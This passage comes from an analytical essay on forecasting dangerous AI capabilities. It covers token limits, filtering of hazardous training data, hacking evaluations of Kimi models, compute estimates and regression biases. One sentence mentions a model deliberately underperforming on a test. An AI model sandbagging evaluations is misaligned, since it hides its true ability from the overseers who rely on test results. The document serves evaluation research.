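| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
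| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual limits were already high.

Hacking tests gave more cause for concern. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models in the study were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore only a minimum for what they could do, and how much more they could do is unknown.

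Newer models generally did better at large limits, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. A test with a tight limit can therefore hide some of the difference between an old model and a new one. If the two scored the same on such a test, a forecaster would have some reason to expect more from the newer model. This supports considering release date, which reflects both compute and better methods. It is weaker evidence for considering training compute itself, because McFadyen and colleagues did not compare the gains with how much training compute each developer had used.

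Parameter count shows how much computation a token limit allows a model. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a limit of 10 million tokens allows a 70-billion-parameter model ten times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter one. Someone with a fixed amount of hardware could therefore let the smaller model work on a task for ten times as many tokens. If the two models scored equally at the 10-million-token limit, the smaller one might be more dangerous.

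For most purposes, it is best to rerun the test with a higher limit on inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of inference compute and comparing generations of models at the same limits. If a model's score has stopped rising as the limit increases, a forecaster has less reason to suspect hidden ability, although different tools or feedback might still reveal some. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they were not. People trying to break into a computer often get this kind of feedback, since they can see whether an attack has worked.

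A model that deliberately underperformed on a test would also score below its true ability, while its training inputs would stay the same.

### Hazardous material removed from the training data

General benchmark scores can miss a deliberate gap in what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues created such a gap by removing text about hazardous biology from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. They made up the difference by training on some of the remaining text more than once. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore had the same parameter count, token count and training compute.

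| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Questions left after removing those that models could guess from the options | 43.2% | 34.7% |

Guessing gives a score of about 25%, so filtering removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance on both sets of questions. The average score on general benchmarks, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and many academic subjects, fell by less than one percentage point.

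A forecaster who knew only the two models' general scores would have made almost the same forecast for both, and also knowing their compute or parameter counts would not have helped. The only input that distinguished them was what the developer had removed from the data. Average pretraining loss can also miss such a gap.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models were substantially resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, which used about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. But the models could use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Knowing that a developer filtered the data therefore helps more in predicting what a model can answer unaided than what it could do with a search engine. The models were small, and WMDP-Bio measures knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to help someone make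 one.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a similar comparison with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving it three attempts at each to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run code of the attacker's choice.

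Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved most of the tasks. It would therefore have been a serious mistake to infer from the news of the filtering that the model could not hack.

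The released model also did well on general coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A filtered model can therefore be a strong programmer, but we would need the unfiltered version's score on the same test to know how much the filtering lowered the result. The evidence that filtering leaves general ability almost intact therefore comes mainly from the biology experiment.

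The two cases may differ because they involve different kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Exploiting software depends partly on such facts but also on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much an estimate of pretraining compute can leave out. It is a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. On the exploit test, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 56.0% to 61.2%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the coding scores alone would have given little reason to expect such a large improvement in hacking. Parameter count and the compute used to pretrain K3 would have given little reason to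 expect it either. The amount of post-training and the tasks it included would have been the most informative inputs. Maier reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training.

### When a better test would do

The main objection to using inputs in these ways is that a better or more specific test would usually provide the same information more directly. For example, Kimi K3 had strong scores on general benchmarks when Moonshot released it in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that it was far behind the leading US models at hacking. K3 produced no full exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, while the leading US models produced one for 20 of the flaws on average.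 In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training data may explain K3's weak hacking scores. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but a forecaster who knew it was true could have expected weak hacking scores before the tests. The institutes' tests would have revealed the gap whatever its cause. Once their results were available, the explanation would have added little to a forecast of how K3 would do on similar tasks.

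The objection also applies to most of the other cases. An evaluator can fine-tune models on the same data, write harder questions or raise the token limit, and each of these tests measures an ability that training inputs give only indirect evidence of. When such a test exists, a forecaster should normally give its result much more weight than the inputs.

But specific tests can have the same faults as general ones. Models could answer half of WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions, and scores on hacking tests were still rising at a limit of 50 million tokens. Training inputs can help an evaluator decide which faults to look for. For example, if a developer has filtered out hazardous biology, it makes sense to test the model both with and without relevant papers in the prompt. If a very large model gets nearly everything right, a harder test is worth the effort.

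A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested. UK AISI and CAISI measured K3 in July. By October, Moonshot had trained the same model further and more than doubled its score on the company's own exploit test, even after removing security-related data. A forecast of what K3 could do in July should have relied on the hacking tests, but a forecast of what someone could turn it into by October also needed to account for the strength of the underlying model and how much more training its developer could afford.

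## Are compute estimates and benchmark scores independent evidence?

A compute estimate provides evidence beyond a benchmark score only if researchers based it on facts about the training run. For several well-known models, researchers lacked those facts and estimated compute from the benchmark scores instead, so a table listing both contains the same evidence twice. Evidence also overlaps when a capability index includes the benchmark it is used to predict, or when a forecaster uses both release date and training compute, which has grown over time.

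### Missing compute figures

Few models have all the figures needed to test whether compute improves a forecast based on scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records up to 12 August 2026 and found that even two of these figures, training compute and task horizon, are rarely available for the same model. The task horizon (or time horizon) is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person takes to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes these horizons, mainly for software tasks.

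| Type of system | Compute figure only | Task horizon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (anyone can download the parameters) | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 1 | 19 | 7 |

Only seven of the 62 systems had both. Nineteen closed systems had no compute figure, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Costa chose the systems partly for their importance and did not try to list every model, so the proportions could differ in a larger sample.

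Disclosure of compute depends on the developer, the release date and whether the weights were published, so the gaps are not random. A forecaster who drops every model without a compute figure is left with open models and mostly older closed ones. A relation fitted to those may not hold for the newest closed models, which often matter most in a forecast of dangerous capabilities. Costa fitted a line to the seven complete cases but treated it only as a description, because it can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of algorithms, data and testing methods.

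The capability results also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single METR programme. Costa squared each source's share of the results and added the squares, which gave 0.542, the same concentration as 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks suited one developer's models, that bias could affect all 52 results, and their number would not reduce it.

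### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI maintains a widely used database of training compute. Its *Estimation* explains that Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware and training time. When the developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. It uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score.

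In 2025 Epoch AI published a list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated the training compute of some of these models from their benchmark scores, including Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o. Its estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as hardware details.

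Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V2 scored as well as a typical comparison model with 4.6 times its compute, and because the method infers compute from benchmark scores, it could not distinguish an efficient model from a large one.

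An inferred figure is therefore a kind of equivalent FLOPs, the unit that Ruan and colleagues use for capability, even though it appears in a column headed "training compute". It leaves out the gap between equivalent and actual compute, which is where a real compute figure adds to the scores. If C′ is a compute figure calculated entirely from B, then

P(D | B, C′) = P(D | B)

because anyone who knows B can work out C′. This holds even if C′ happens to be close to the truth.

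Treating compute inferred from a benchmark score as real compute data can make a forecast worse. In the simple model from earlier, with a benchmark reliability of 0.8, the average score at compute C is 0.7C, so a forecaster might infer a compute of 2 from a score of 1.4. Putting both numbers into the joint formula gives a capability estimate of 1.40, although the score alone supports only 1.12. The inferred compute is no evidence against the high score being luck, because it would be 2 whether or not luck had produced the score. Across all AI models, the average squared error is 0.25 with inferred compute, compared with 0.20 for the score alone and 0.168 for the score with real compute.

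The result depends on how the forecaster estimates the missing compute figure. Models that score 1.4 have an average compute of 0.78, and putting that into the formula gives 1.12, the same as using the score alone. Using this average is harmless but adds no information.

Epoch AI tells users to exclude inferred figures from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. Users can find these figures through the database's "Training compute estimation method" field. This may miss some cases, because scores can also influence estimates indirectly. For example, Epoch AI reasoned that Claude Opus 4 must have used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure came from scores. It also judged that GPT-4.1 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5. Epoch AI searched leaderboards for candidates for the list too, so it was more likely to notice a large model that scored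 well than one that scored badly.

Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores can still be useful in analyses that don't already include those scores. Epoch AI added inferred figures for 11 models to a study of how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere, and the results barely changed.

The method does not fill the gaps for many newer models either. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra computation when answering and may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the comparison models and probably benefited from better algorithms, so the method would have overestimated its compute.

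Figures based on the training run can also be imprecise. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. Suppose compute varies between models with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. In the simple model, using exact compute alongside the score reduces the unexplained variance in capability by 16%. The reduction would be 14% with "confident" estimates, 10% with "likely" ones and 7% with "speculative" ones.

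### Many benchmarks, one capability

Benchmark scores overlap with each other as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes use of this by combining many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a single capability value, the ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes with the ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% as the ECI goes from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59%.

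Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models did not all have to take the same tests, because the benchmarks they shared linked the rest to a common scale. Epoch AI's current version of the index still uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about compute or release date. A forecaster can therefore combine the index with a real compute figure, using joint weights. But adding the index to the scores used to calculate it would count those scores twice.

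A single index works reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These correlations make three high scores much weaker evidence than three independent findings. In the invented population of 2,000 models, a high score multiplied the odds of passing the dangerous-capability test by 6. Suppose a model scores high on three benchmarks that all measure the same capability perfectly. Multiplying by 6 three times would turn odds of 1:9 into 216:9, a probability of 96%. The correct probability is still 40%, the pass rate among models known to have high capability, because every score after the first adds no information,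 however many such benchmarks there are.

Benchmarks contain errors, so a second one helps, but each further one adds less. If the correlation of 0.73 comes entirely from one shared capability, a single benchmark measures that capability with a reliability of about 0.73. Averaging two benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.84, five to 0.93 and ten to 0.96.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but similar benchmarks probably share some. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, a test involving images. If a developer has concentrated on coding, a second coding benchmark may overstate its models' general capability in the same way as the first. The index has no term for shared errors. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly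 double its weight, even though the questions and answers would not change. Epoch AI avoids one form of this problem for the FrontierMath mathematics tests by using only the newer version's score when a model has scores on both. But it counts ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as separate benchmarks.

The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI warns that they tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates, especially if few models have been tested on them. METR's task horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it may disagree more with other benchmarks. Like reliability, the correlation is lower among similar models. A correlation of 0.73 among all models would fall to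 about 0.40 in a group with half the spread in capability. A forecaster comparing this year's leading models therefore can't assume that one benchmark can replace another as well as the published correlations suggest.

### Keeping the target out of the index

If an index includes the target benchmark, it partly predicts that benchmark's score from the score itself. Pimpale and colleagues left each target benchmark out of their predictor to avoid this error, which is called leakage.

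Including the target benchmark in an index can have a large effect when a model has few scores. Suppose an index is the average of four benchmarks, and each pair has a correlation of 0.73. If the target is one of the four, the index explains 80% of the variation in the target's scores. An average of the other three explains only 65%. Even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, an index that included the target would still explain 25%. With 40 benchmarks, including the target would raise the figure only from 72% to 74%. In Ho and colleagues' data, however, the average model had about seven scores. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, and notes that a strong correlation is expected because the ECI is calculated from them.

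Ho and colleagues ran a cleaner test with METR's task horizons, which were not part of the index at the time. They fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the available models, and kept the rest to check the fit. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

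Repeating this test with today's published index would not be a fair check. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 components, among them METR Time Horizons and two hacking tests, Cybench and ExploitBench. A forecaster predicting any of these needs to refit the index without it. Otherwise, the method will look more accurate on past models than it will be on a new one, which has no score yet on the benchmark being predicted.

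The same problem applies to Epoch AI's separate cyber index, which might be the obvious predictor for hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general ones and estimates the difficulties and slopes of all of them jointly. It then calculates each model's cyber capability from the cybersecurity scores. To predict results on one of those tests, a forecaster should remove it before the joint fit, because removing it only at the final step would leave its influence on the other benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Related tests can stay in if their results will be available when the forecaster makes the real prediction.

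### Release date

Release date partly measures the same thing as compute, because later models usually use more compute. They also usually have better algorithms and data, so forecasters who use release date when compute figures are missing capture all three.

The effect of more compute on benchmark results is hard to separate from the effect of better algorithms. The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's task horizons with Epoch AI's compute figures and found that models with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long. Compute explained 73% of the variation in horizon, but release date was more closely correlated with horizon than compute was. The post acknowledges that the factor of five includes an unknown contribution from better algorithms. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as the older GPT-3.5 but had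 a much longer horizon. Using only GPT models gave a factor of 3.2, but that estimate is based on just four data points.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows the same pattern within one company. OpenAI's research and training compute and its models' task horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. Two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated whether or not one causes the other.

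To hold algorithms fixed, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families. This is better evidence than the trend over time that compute matters, although the researchers do not consider two families decisive. They also had to estimate Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores. Those estimates can help show how capability rises with compute, but using them to test whether benchmarks predict horizons would be circular, which is also the problem with compute inferred from benchmark scores.

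Ho and colleagues also used model families, in this case three generations of Llama, to separate compute from other improvements. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units on their original scale. Under their formula linking capability to horizons, the estimates for each family imply that ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 to 5.5 times as long. The blog post's factor of five falls within that range, so this comparison can't show how much of it came from better algorithms.

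By the same estimates, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, compute in the largest language models developed outside China grew 4.8-fold a year. That growth would account for about 0.26 units of the yearly rise. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 units a year to improvements other than compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The two figures add up to roughly the whole rise, but this is not an independent check, because the researchers calculated the second by subtracting the effect of compute.

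Suppose a new model comes out a year after an earlier leading model and has 4.8 times the compute. Release date alone predicts a gain of 0.55. A forecaster who adds 0.26 for compute gets 0.81, nearly 50% more, but this counts compute growth twice because the 0.55 already includes a typical year's growth. In a formula with both predictors, the weight on date should fall to about 0.30 a year. If the new model had used no more compute than the earlier one, that formula would predict a gain of 0.30, while date alone would still predict 0.55.

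A forecast based only on date assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown might affect AI progress, using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, AI reaches a one-month task horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. The size of the delay depends on their assumption that the compute available for experiments limits progress in algorithms.

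## What happens when benchmark scores are held fixed to estimate the effect of compute?

Comparing models with equal benchmark scores usually gives a misleading estimate of how much extra compute raises a dangerous capability. Compute acts largely through the abilities that the scores measure, so holding the scores fixed removes much of its effect. The comparison can even make extra compute appear to reduce danger when it increases it.

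The error matters most to a government considering a limit on training compute, because the government needs to know how much D would change if developers used less compute.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of compute on D is how much D would change if someone changed a model's compute and let everything that depends on compute change too. The direct effect is how much D would change if someone changed compute but held a mediator, such as latent capability, fixed. In the simple model from earlier, the total effect is 0.7 per unit of log compute, and the direct effect is zero because compute affects D only through capability.

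A government deciding on a limit needs the total effect. The direct effect matters for a narrower question, such as whether large models carry risks that do not come from their general capability.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use the name overcontrol bias for the error that Schisterman and colleagues call overadjustment bias. For a linear model in which compute acts only through capability, the formula that Cinelli and colleagues derive amounts to

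coefficient on compute = total effect × (1 − r) / (1 − a²r)

where r is the reliability of the score and a is the correlation between log compute and capability. This gives the 0.23 found earlier for a = 0.7 and r = 0.8, and zero for a perfect score. A better benchmark therefore improves a forecast but makes this estimate worse.

Suppose that a model is dangerous if its capability is above 1.4, and that a policy limits log compute to 1. Half of the models with a log compute of 2 are dangerous. If developers had trained the same models with a log compute of 1, only 16% would be. An analyst who took 0.23 as the effect of compute would predict 37%, and so would underestimate the limit's effect by more than half.

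Leaving scores out does not guarantee a correct estimate either. Skilled developers may attract more money and so use more compute, which would make skill a confounder, a common cause of compute and D. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, warned that estimates can be biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for something the treatment may have changed. He thought adjusting could be advisable when the later variable stands in for an important earlier one that nobody recorded. His example was using test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school.

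A finished model's benchmark score could also serve as a proxy for its developer's skill, but holding that score fixed would remove the effect of the model's own compute from the estimate. A better proxy would be the score of a small model that the developer trained before choosing the large model's compute, because it reflects the developer's skill and the large training run cannot have affected it.

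### When more compute looks safer

Suppose that a benchmark score depends on compute and on efficiency, Q, which is what the developer's methods and data contribute:

B = C + Q  
D = βC + γQ

The units are such that one unit of Q raises the score as much as one unit of log compute. Suppose also that compute and efficiency are unrelated across models, so β is the total effect of compute on D. Since Q = B − C, the second equation becomes

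D = γB + (β − γ)C

A regression of D on the score and compute will therefore give compute a coefficient of β − γ. The coefficient is negative whenever efficiency matters more than compute for the dangerous capability, even if adding compute always makes a model more dangerous.

Efficiency could well matter more if it comes from training that builds the dangerous skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's extra post-training did for hacking.

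The table shows four models with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.7.

| Model | Log compute (C) | Efficiency (Q) | Benchmark score (B) | Dangerous capability (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

At either level of efficiency, an extra unit of log compute raises D by 0.4. X and Y have the same score, but X used more compute and is less dangerous by 0.3. An analyst who compared only those two might advise a government to relax its limit on compute. D would then rise by 0.4 for each unit of log compute developers added.

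The score is a collider here, because compute and efficiency both affect it. Compute and efficiency are unrelated across all models, but among models with equal scores, those with more compute must be less efficient. Holding the score fixed therefore means comparing models that have more compute with models that are more efficient, and efficiency raises D more than compute does.

Peña's proof that the sign cannot reverse does not apply here because a second path links compute to D through the score and efficiency (C → B ← Q → D).

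Cinelli and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. Babies whose mothers smoked had higher mortality than other babies overall, but lower mortality among babies with low birth weight. A plausible explanation is that low birth weight must have another cause when the mother did not smoke, such as a birth defect, and that these other causes are often more dangerous than smoking. The comparison does not show that smoking protects low-weight babies.

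### Samples of released or frontier models

Studying only models that scored well can cause the same problem, even if the regression doesn't include the score. The next table shows the results of regressing D on compute alone in samples chosen by benchmark score. It uses the same values of β and γ and assumes that log compute and efficiency are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Models in the sample | Correlation between compute and efficiency | Estimated effect of compute on D |
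|---|---|---|
| All models | 0 | 0.40 |
| Top half by score | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| Top tenth by score | −0.71 | −0.10 |
| Top hundredth by score | −0.82 | −0.18 |

A model with little compute must have been very efficient to reach the top tenth, so within that group compute appears to lower D. The narrower the sample, the closer the estimate comes to β − γ, which is −0.3.

The sample will have this bias if researchers define "frontier" models as those with the highest scores, but not if they define them as those with the most compute, because choosing models by compute does not make compute and efficiency related. Choosing by compute does narrow the range of compute in the sample, so the estimate will be less precise, but it will still be centred on 0.4.

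Selection can also depend on D itself. If developers withheld the more dangerous half of these models, the estimate from the released half would be 0.17. Cinelli and colleagues point to a similar bias in studies of nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, where men's average height appeared to fall while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the studies used military records, and taller men may have been less likely to enlist because they had better civilian opportunities. Selecting on the outcome does not create an effect where there is none, so researchers could still use released models to test whether compute has any effect.

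### Estimating the direct effect

Holding capability fixed is the right approach for an analyst who wants the direct effect of compute, but the estimate will be wrong if something unmeasured affects both capability and danger. Suppose a benchmark measures general capability perfectly, and compute affects D only through that capability. Practice at programming also raises general capability, and it makes a model better at hacking in ways that the benchmark does not measure. If nobody recorded how much programming practice each model had, Cinelli and colleagues' algebra gives compute a coefficient of

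−(effect of compute on capability) × (effect of practice on capability) × (effect of practice on D) / (1 − a²)

With effects of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and a = 0.7, the coefficient on compute is −0.14 / 0.51, or −0.27, although compute's true direct effect is zero. Models with equal capability but less compute have usually had more practice, and the regression wrongly attributes the effect of that practice to compute. Without the benchmark score, the regression would correctly estimate the total effect of compute if compute and practice were unrelated.

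Measurement error in the score biases the coefficient in the opposite direction. The two biases can partly cancel, so compute may have a direct effect even if the coefficient is close to zero.

### Why one regression cannot estimate every effect

Researchers often report a coefficient for every variable in a regression, and readers can mistake them all for the same kind of effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013) call this mistake *The Table 2 Fallacy*, because epidemiology papers usually print these coefficients in their second table. Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. In their diagram, age and smoking each affect the risk of both HIV and stroke. If the diagram is complete, the coefficient for HIV represents its total effect. But the coefficient for smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely, and the coefficient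 for age leaves out its effects through smoking and HIV.

If some unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV estimate is still correct, because holding smoking and age fixed removes the confounding. But the smoking estimate is wrong, because it includes some of the unmeasured factor's effect. The age estimate is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so holding smoking fixed makes them related. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect that the regression was designed to estimate, or using a separate regression for each variable.

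*On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (Hünermund and Louw, 2020) uses a simulation of 1,000 cases to show how large the error can be. The estimated effect of the treatment was 0.97, close to the true value of 1. The control variable's coefficient was 0.54, which matched neither its direct effect of 0 nor its total effect, through the treatment, of 1. Hünermund and Louw also found that about 47% of the papers using standard regressions in two management journals drew conclusions from the coefficients of their control variables.

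The score's coefficient in a regression of D on benchmark score and compute is also not the effect of raising the score. For example, training a model on leaked questions would raise its score without making it more dangerous. *LeakScale* (2026) estimates the effect of leaks by experiment, controlling how much benchmark material a model sees and measuring how its score changes. The equivalent experiment for compute is to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and compare their results on the dangerous-capability test, without adjusting for other scores.

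### Compute, date and developer

Few developers can afford that experiment at the frontier, so researchers rely on existing models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their outcome was the score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and they fitted

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

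The period term covers improvements shared by all developers, and the developer term covers lasting differences between companies. The model term is whatever remains.

This regression holds no other measure of capability fixed, so it avoids overcontrol bias from scores. It implies that ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. The standard error is 0.19, so the data are consistent with a rise to anywhere from 39% to 58%.

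Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all the models when its contribution is averaged over every order in which the predictors can be added. This percentage depends on how widely compute varies in the sample as well as on how strongly it affects performance, so it isn't an effect size. Here, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. In a group of models with nearly equal compute, the percentage would be close to zero even if the effect of compute were just as strong.

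Whether developer is a confounder depends on which effect we want to estimate. Developers decide how much compute to give a model, and their methods and data also affect its score. Developer is therefore a common cause of compute and score when we estimate the effect of one model's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues were right to hold it fixed.

A company's total compute affects its models partly through its "secret sauce", which Mertens and colleagues count as including high-quality datasets and teacher models. Companies use compute to test new methods and to train large models that then help to teach smaller ones. With less compute, a company might have had a worse teacher model. The regression by Mertens and colleagues would miss that loss, so it could understate the effect of limiting a company's total compute.

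The adjustment also assumes that a developer's advantage stays constant, so if a company improved its methods as it trained larger models, some of that improvement would count as an effect of compute. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth time trend barely changed how much was attributed to each factor, which is some reassurance that improvements shared across the industry are not being counted as an effect of compute.

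Another weakness is that the researchers placed smaller developers in three groups by the average compute of their models. Holding the group fixed removes differences in compute but not necessarily differences in skill. Cinelli and colleagues show that this can amplify any remaining confounding. If the groups accounted for half of the variation in compute and were connected with scores only through compute, the remaining bias would double.

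The developer coefficients suggest that Microsoft used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. These estimates leave out a company's ability to obtain more compute, so reading them as its whole advantage would be an example of the Table 2 fallacy. They may also include the effect of practice for the test, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could explain much of the apparent advantage of newer models.

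Models from the same developer also differed in efficiency. After the researchers accounted for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. By the regression's formula, two models that far apart could score 60% and 30% with the same compute. This variation is large enough for the collider problem to matter in practice, because models with equal scores will often have used very different amounts of compute.

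### The estimate for frontier models

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They get this figure by dividing up the scores of the top models in the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and GPT-4.5 (84.6%). Compute's share of the score was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The table shows how they break down the difference between the two scores.

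| Source of the difference | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Improvements shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The researchers chose these models for their high scores but estimated the effect of compute from the full sample, so the selection did not reverse the effect the way it did in the invented example. But the result depends heavily on two models and on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the model term would rise from −1.3 to −0.5.

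Without the models whose compute came from that outside source, DeepSeek V3 became the top recent model, with a score of 73.2%. Compute was still the largest factor, contributing 1.5 of a total rise of about 1.8.

Compute may also matter less among large models. In a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient was 0.47, compared with 1.10 for the smaller half. Errors in the compute figures could have lowered the estimate for large models, or extra compute may really improve them less. If 0.47 applied to the whole range between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two thirds.

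The study left out reasoning models such as o1. When the researchers added the ten they had found, frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute, although compute was still the main factor. The study also didn't measure any dangerous capability. A government can't tell from an effect of 0.79 on MMLU-Pro what ten times the compute would do to a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

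### The base model as a common cause

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) studied how one capability affects another, using scores on six benchmarks for 3,360 models whose base model could be identified. Many models are fine-tuned from the same base model, and those with a strong base tend to be good at everything. Scores in mathematics and instruction following could therefore rise together even if neither ability affected the other, so the researchers treated the base model as a common cause and looked for relations between capabilities among models that shared one.

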